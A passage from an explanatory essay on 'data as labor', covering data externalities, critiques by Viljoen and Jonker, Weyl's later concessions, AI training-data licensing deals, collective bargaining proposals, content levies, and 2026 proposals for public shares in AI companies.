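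Paul-Olivier Dehaye, the founder of a data-rights nonprofit, told Vice that a month of location data shows where somebody lives, shops and goes out, so the buyer has no need to pay for the next month. But EFF, citing the technology policy researcher Dipayan Ghosh, said that much behavioral data goes out of date and companies keep coming back for more. Both can be true, since a person's home address changes less often than their interest in buying a car. A strike only threatens a company that needs new data, so a data union would have little leverage unless Ghosh is right about most of the data its members supply.

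### Data about other people

Selling personal data would still be a problem even if selling privacy were acceptable and every seller were well off and fully informed, because one person's data often reveals things about other people. Economists call this a data externality.

In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) used an example with two users to show how prices fall when one person's data reveals information about another. A platform wants to predict the characteristics of two very similar users. The first values her privacy less than the platform values her information, so she sells. Her data tells the platform nearly everything about the second user, who then has almost no privacy left to protect and will also sell cheaply. But the second user's data also reveals the first user's information, so the first user's price collapses too, and the platform gets both users'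 data for close to nothing.

A hypothetical example with two users, Ann and Beth, illustrates the losses. Full information about each is worth $100 to the platform. Ann values her privacy at $50, and Beth values hers at $200. If the correlation between the two women is 0.9, each one's data reveals 81 percent (0.9 squared) of what there is to learn about the other.

| | Ann | Beth |
|---|---|---|
| Value she puts on her privacy | $50 | $200 |
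| Share of it already lost once the other sells | 81 percent | 81 percent |
| Lowest price she will then accept | $9.50 | $38 |
| Her loss after being paid | $40.50 | $162 |

The platform pays $47.50 for information worth $200 to it, while Ann and Beth lose privacy worth $250 to them. The three would be $50 better off in total if nobody had sold anything. Even Ann, who was willing to sell from the start, loses more than she receives.

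The sale is wasteful only because Beth values her privacy so highly. If she valued it at less than $100, it would make sense for both women to share their data, and the low prices would affect only who got the money. The harm therefore depends on people valuing privacy differently.

Acemoglu and colleagues cited Posner and Weyl among those who thought that data markets could balance privacy against the benefits of data. Their model shows why a market may fail to do so. It also undermines the common inference that people who give up their data for very little must not care about privacy. The price in the model includes free services, so the market can fail in the same way when users receive no money, and the argument does not apply only to cash payments.

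Competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse. A tax set separately for each person could solve it but would be impractical. Acemoglu and colleagues suggested passing data through an intermediary that would remove what one person's data reveals about others.

A union offers another solution, at least for Ann and Beth. At $9.50 and $38, neither would want to sell if the other refused, so it would also be stable for both to refuse. The model rules this out by assuming that when users could settle on more than one outcome, the platform gets the one it prefers. A union of both women would ask for at least $250, more than the platform could profitably pay, so there would be no sale. But if Ann stayed out of the union, the platform could pay her $50 and still learn 81 percent of what it wanted to know about Beth.

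Viljoen argued that companies collect data mainly to find patterns across a population, which they then apply to anyone who shares the relevant traits, including people who never supplied any data. She thought the law had almost entirely missed this feature of data. She grouped Posner and Weyl with Yang as "propertarian" reformers, who want to give each person a right to sell their data. Such a right lets people bargain over their own data but gives no say to others affected by their decisions.

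She was less convinced by the practical objection that a system of tiny payments would be too complicated, since advertising auctions already handle billions of instant transactions. She had stronger doubts that users would organise, because they are scattered, do not think of themselves as a group, and are not hurt by data collection in the way that workers are hurt by a brutal workplace.

Her argument also applies to much of what EFF wanted. An opt-in rule protects Beth if she is careless, but it doesn't protect her when Ann consents. The approach favored by the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian has the same limitation. She told ITBusiness.ca that systems should protect privacy by default, even if a person does nothing. But a legal limit on what companies may do with data applies regardless of who consents. Vice preferred a bill of this kind from Senator Sherrod Brown, which would have strictly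 limited the collection, use and sharing of personal data.

Viljoen wanted public, democratic institutions to decide which data a company should collect and for what purposes. This would give Beth a vote, though others could outvote her.

### What Weyl conceded

Weyl had begun moving in this direction before most of these criticisms appeared. In 2019 the legal scholar Hanoch Dagan reviewed *Radical Markets* and criticised it for paying too little attention to autonomy, people's ability to direct their own lives. In *A Crossroads, Not an Island*, Hitzig and Weyl replied that autonomy does not mean independence from other people. They argued that a person's particular combination of communities makes her an individual, so a good society gives people many groups to belong to and the freedom to move between them. They compared the collective side of data as labor with Tocqueville's and Arendt's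 view that organisations between the citizen and the state protect liberty.

This reply is a stronger argument against an ideal of self-sufficiency than against EFF's position. A person can owe her identity to her communities and still want to keep her medical records from an advertiser. The reply also creates a difficulty for data as labor, because if people are formed by their relationships, their data will describe those relationships. Hitzig and Weyl admitted that the book's chapter on data had a "primarily individualistic focus" that conflicted with their view.

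In December 2020, Weyl wrote in *Why I Am not a Market Radical* that most data is social and "cannot meaningfully be owned by individuals". The data-as-labor chapter opens with a story in which a user is persuaded to share something that is mostly about other people, and Weyl called this choice of example ludicrous. He also thought the chapter had concentrated on winning users a share of the money and neglected privacy, false information and who holds power online.

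He still supported data unions. In 2018 his reason had been bargaining power, but he now thought the social nature of data was perhaps the strongest reason. If data belongs to nobody in particular, no single user has the right to sell it, so a union is needed.

RadicalxChange, the foundation that Weyl set up to develop the book's ideas, proposed "data coalitions" along these lines, in which an organisation manages many people's data and negotiates over it on their behalf. A coalition that included both Ann and Beth could take account of the harm each might do to the other. It would have no reason to do the same for outsiders, and everyone's data contains information about people outside any group they are likely to join.

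### Is it work?

This debate leaves open whether supplying data is labor. Jonker (2025), in *Is Data Labor?*, gave two answers, depending on what "labor" means.

Jonker used the everyday meaning of "work" to explain why data as labor strikes so many people as odd, though he did not think this settled the matter. In that sense, work is important, takes effort, and deserves other people's patience, thanks and pay. A professional video-game player who is late for dinner because he is practising can say that he is working, but someone playing for fun cannot. Most activity that produces data does not fit this meaning. A professor who searches for an article is working for her university, but few people would say that she is also working for Google, even though Google learns from her search.

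Jonker's second answer is based on the purpose of labor law, which lets workers organise because their bargaining position is weak. Most people have to work, their employer can usually replace them more easily than they can replace their income, and an employment contract leaves the employer a lot of discretion. Internet users are in much the same position. Nearly all of them give up data, a platform loses little when one of them leaves, and it can later use the data in ways nobody foresaw. Jonker concluded that data should be treated similarly to labor, and that data unions and strikes deserved serious study.

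He also thought that breaking up the platforms would not be enough, because even a smaller company loses little when one user leaves. This is a better argument for a union than Posner and Weyl's monopsony argument, which relied on evidence from Mechanical Turk and Bing.

But tenants often have weak bargaining power too, and they can form unions without anyone calling rent a kind of labor. Jonker's argument supports borrowing the methods of labor law, whatever people call the data. Those methods are designed to strengthen the seller, so they do little for someone like Beth when Ann is selling.

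## Generative AI, collective bargaining and public shares in AI (2023 to 2026)

Chatbots and image generators revived the question of whether to pay people for their data. Companies train these programs on huge collections of writing, pictures and computer code, much of it copied from public websites. The data that Posner and Weyl wrote about in 2018 came mostly from people using free services, who got the service in return. A novelist whose books are in a training set may get nothing, and few people would deny that writing a novel is work.

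The change also made data strikes less effective. Facebook would have lost its striking users' attention within a day, but AI companies already hold copies of much of the public internet, and a writer who stops publishing can't take her old articles back. Since 2023, people who want to share out the money from AI have looked to licences, collective bargaining and shares in the companies.

### Who gets paid when AI companies buy data

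AI companies buy some of their training material, mostly from publishers and websites. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2026), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, listed 24 major deals and counted seven that paid the people who had made the material. They first released this review in October 2025. Their list includes these deals:

| Material and buyer | Price | Do the creators get a share? |
|---|---|---|
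| HarperCollins books, Microsoft | $5,000 a title | Yes, half |
| Le Monde articles, OpenAI and Perplexity | Undisclosed | Yes, 25 percent goes to journalists |
| Independent music, European AI music firms | €0.30 to €2 a track | Yes |
| Unpublished videos, OpenAI and Meta | $1 to $4 a minute | Yes |
| News Corp articles, OpenAI | Over $250 million for five years | No |
| Reddit posts, Google | About $60 million a year | No |
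| Freepik pictures, unnamed AI firms | 2 to 4 cents each | No |

The seven also include Mercor, a company with revenue of about $450 million a year that pays experts by the hour to produce training data for AI labs. This is plainly data as labor, since the experts know they are working. Posner and Weyl had predicted that AI would need better data than people give away for free, and Mercor's growth supports that prediction, though it doesn't help people whose old blog posts are already in a training set.

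Not all of the other 17 deals show companies refusing to pay creators. The list marks several as unclear, partial or not applicable, and one seller that shared nothing, Planet Labs, sells images from its own satellites.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argued that individuals were excluded because they operate on too small a scale. A single writer has no bargaining power and too little to sell for an AI lab to consider a deal. A platform like Reddit collects posts from its users under its terms of service and sells them in bulk. Le Monde's journalists did better because they had a union. Buyers also can't judge data without examining it, at which point they can copy it, so both sides tend to rely on brokers.

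Licences would pay casual contributors very little even if the platforms passed on every cent. Freepik licensed about 200 million pictures for about $6 million, an average of 3 cents each, so someone who had contributed 1,000 would have earned about $30. Licences can pay professional authors a worthwhile amount. HarperCollins authors, for example, got $2,500 a title.

The review also reported that AI performance improves with more data according to a power law, with an exponent usually between 0.3 and 0.5. If a model's commercial value followed the same curve, paying everyone the marginal value of their data would take 30 to 50 percent of the commercial value, compared with 10 percent in the invented example, which used an exponent of 0.1. But nobody knows whether revenue follows these curves, which describe technical performance.

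Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, who do not cite Posner and Weyl, reject counting data as labor in economic models. They want economists to treat data as a separate input because several companies can use the same data at once, but not the same hour of somebody's work.

Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) cite *Radical Markets* and Yang's Data Dividend Project in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*. Of the 73 publicly disclosed data deals they collected, only six shared revenue. The deals with known prices totaled $677.3 million, and the researchers concluded that creators' royalties "round to almost zero".

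That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. Of the 73 deals, 57 had no public price, and only one of the six with revenue sharing had a known payment, the $2,500 a book from HarperCollins. Jia and colleagues also left Le Monde out of their six, although Oderinwale and Kazlauskas counted it as paying journalists. Two of the six shared money with news publishers, who may not pass it on.

They proposed a marketplace that would work in stages:

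- A developer describes the task it wants its model to perform.
- The marketplace runs small experiments to predict which combination of datasets would help most.
- The owners of those datasets form a temporary data union for that task.
- The developer bids for the bundle or pays according to the predicted improvement, perhaps with a share of later revenue.
- The members divide the money, for example by Shapley value, a formula that averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined.

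Shapley values add up to the full amount being divided. In the hypothetical service with a million identical users, each user's Shapley value would be the full dollar, although the service would lose only 10 cents if one user left. But the formula only divides what the buyer has agreed to pay, and a buyer has no reason to pay the full value if it can get similar data elsewhere. Jia and colleagues admitted that competition between sellers could push down the price of easily replaced data, and left that problem for future research. They had not built or tested the marketplace.

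### Bargaining as a group

In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025), Vincent, Prewitt and Li put more emphasis on organising the sellers. They say they draw on data as labor, and they cite the 2018 paper by Arrieta Ibarra, Weyl and others. Matthew Prewitt works at Weyl's foundation, RadicalxChange, so the influence is documented.

Vincent and colleagues start from the fact that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition drives its price toward zero. People who produce it have usually earned a living only because something such as copyright or secrecy limited copying, or because a government or patron paid them. AI removes part of that protection because it can extract a text's useful facts and ideas, which copyright does not cover. Vincent and colleagues expect people to respond by publishing less or keeping more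 secret, while the companies with the most capital profit from whatever is still public.

Their remedy is for journalists, researchers, artists and other groups to form joint ventures that pool the rights to their information. Each venture would appoint a trusted representative to negotiate with AI companies over what they may do with the data, what they must report and what they pay. Members would also publish and license their work in ways that stop AI companies from training on it without a deal, since the companies would otherwise have little reason to negotiate.

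The main legal obstacle to collective bargaining is antitrust law, which in the United States generally bars competing sellers from agreeing on prices. Employees' unions are exempt, but freelance writers and publishers usually are not. Posner and Weyl expected a data union to organize as a labor union for this reason, so whether data counts as labor could matter in court as well as in economics.

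Vincent and colleagues instead asked the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department to issue a "safe harbor", a rule or guidance confirming that such ventures are legal. They wanted it to cover data protection rules as well, since a venture may hold many people's records. They thought states might also be able to help, through a doctrine that shields some state-backed arrangements from federal antitrust law. Copyright is another difficulty. If courts treat AI training as fair use, which allows some copying without permission, creators can bargain only over material they can physically keep from the companies.

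Organising by profession partly answers Viljoen's doubt that scattered users would ever see themselves as a group. Journalists already do, and many have unions. Bargaining over a whole archive also makes more sense than bargaining over one person's clicks. But a coalition of publishers loses much of its leverage if its biggest members sell separately, as News Corp did. Keeping more information behind barriers would also harm readers and researchers, who benefit from free access.

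The data externality remains even when people form coalitions. Vincent and colleagues hoped to form them around new kinds of data, including detailed genetic records, but a genetic record also describes the person's relatives, who may not have joined.

### Levies and government schemes

Open Future, a European think tank, wants to replace bargaining over individual works with a compulsory payment. Its *Sharing the Value of AI training*, published on 10 November 2026, proposes that any company selling access to an AI model in the European Union pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund. The rule would cover models trained on publicly available content, wherever they were trained. Research would be exempt, and so would releasing a model under an open-source licence unless somebody supplied the model commercially.

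In return, creators would lose their current right under EU copyright law to keep publicly available work out of commercial data mining. They could still put work behind a paywall and license it separately. Most of the fund would go to creators and other rightholders through collective management organisations, like those that distribute music royalties, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest, a fixed share, would go to libraries, museums, open knowledge projects and public broadcasters.

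Open Future rejects individual licensing because even a well-functioning market could not reach most of the content used in training. The largest developers make deals with the largest rightholders, which leaves out small creators and small AI companies. This is consistent with the reviews of data deals. Its plan follows a call by the French AI company Mistral for a European content levy, and Open Future consulted Mistral while writing it.

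The plan avoids the antitrust problem and the need to measure what each person's data contributes to a model. It resembles data as labor only in paying contributors, because its legal basis is copyright and market access. It takes away contributors' power to refuse, which was the point of a union, and it pays only for published works, so people whose searches or chats train a model would have no claim. Keller's earlier white paper, *Beyond AI and copyright* (2025), also put the survival of shared sources of knowledge ahead of individual creators' rights.

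India's government has considered something similar. In December 2025 its industry department released a working paper proposing to make AI companies pay for training in proportion to their revenue, according to Bot Populi, an online publication on digital policy. Collective management organisations would distribute the money to registered rightholders. Bot Populi objected that this leaves out everyone else who maintains freely available knowledge.

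Brazil took an approach closer to Lanier's. In 2025 its state-owned technology company, Dataprev, announced a pilot with the American firm DrumWave for digital wallets that would let people sell access to their data. Each person would decide alone whether to sell, so the wallets would not give users a union's bargaining power or protect other people described in their data.

### Shares in AI companies

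Giving the public a stake in AI companies avoids having to price data. The idea had support from both American parties in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that in early June President Trump had suggested the government might take stakes in leading AI companies and give pieces of them to the public.

Senator Bernie Sanders made the most detailed proposal. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Fortune (2026) gave the threshold as $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would hold the stock and use its voting rights to block decisions that hurt the public. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. That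 matches a payout of $350 billion from a $7 trillion fund, but the fund's size depends on AI companies keeping their June 2026 valuations. The bill has not become law.

Sanders justified the tax in terms close to data as labor. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a New York Times essay published before the bill, he wrote that AI companies had used people's books, code and conversations "without permission, without acknowledgment, without compensation". He did not mention Posner or Weyl. His models were the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, and he treated humanity's knowledge as a public resource instead of asking for wages for the people who had produced it.

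That same month, seven years after his data dividend speech, Newsom called for a "national public equity fund" in *It's time for a national billionaires’ tax and a new social compact*. The fund would give every American a stake in the AI economy and could help pay for severance and portable benefits for laid-off workers. He did not say how large it would be or how it would acquire its shares, and Clanton and Carson (2026), in *Newsom Floats Federal Wealth Tax After California Deal Fails*, also noted the lack of detail. He called for federal action but did not offer a bill, and he did not mention his data dividend. In 2019 he had said that people deserved money because their data was valuable, but he now based his case on the damage that automation might do to their jobs.

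Some AI companies have made their own offers. On 18 October, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, pledged 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. Under Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might donate to nonprofits or pay particular groups directly, and Anthropic gave the example of helping workers affected by AI. The offer resembles a data dividend only in its possible payments, since it does not depend on anyone having supplied data.

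Anthropic will own the fund, a limited liability company. In *A Share of the Rent*, Cellini (2026) objected that the public would be the beneficiary while Anthropic kept control. He also pointed out that a limited liability company, unlike a private foundation, does not have to pay out 5 percent a year. He cited a Forbes estimate that the shares would be worth about $100 billion if Anthropic listed at $2 trillion. A 5 percent annual payout would be about $15 for each American.

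By 28 October Cellini had found no sign that Anthropic had scheduled the stockholder vote. The company went public in November, and Zinner (2026) reported in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the seven co-founders now hold 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote. They could therefore approve the pledge alone if Anthropic put it to an ordinary vote.

Public stakes in AI avoid several of the older objections to data as labor. Like a tax-funded dividend, they do not tempt poor people to sell their privacy, and a flat payment cannot favor people whose data is more informative. But they give nobody a reason to supply better data, and they leave companies free to collect as much as before. A public that depends on AI profits might become less willing to restrict that collection.

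Sanders's commission could use its votes to impose limits, which comes closer to Viljoen's demand for democratic control than Newsom's outline or Anthropic's pledge. But its members would answer to Americans and the payments would go to Americans, although people all over the world wrote the material used to train the models. A family of four would get a little over $4,000 a year from half the stock of the largest AI companies, about a fifth of what Posner and Weyl estimated data payments might bring.
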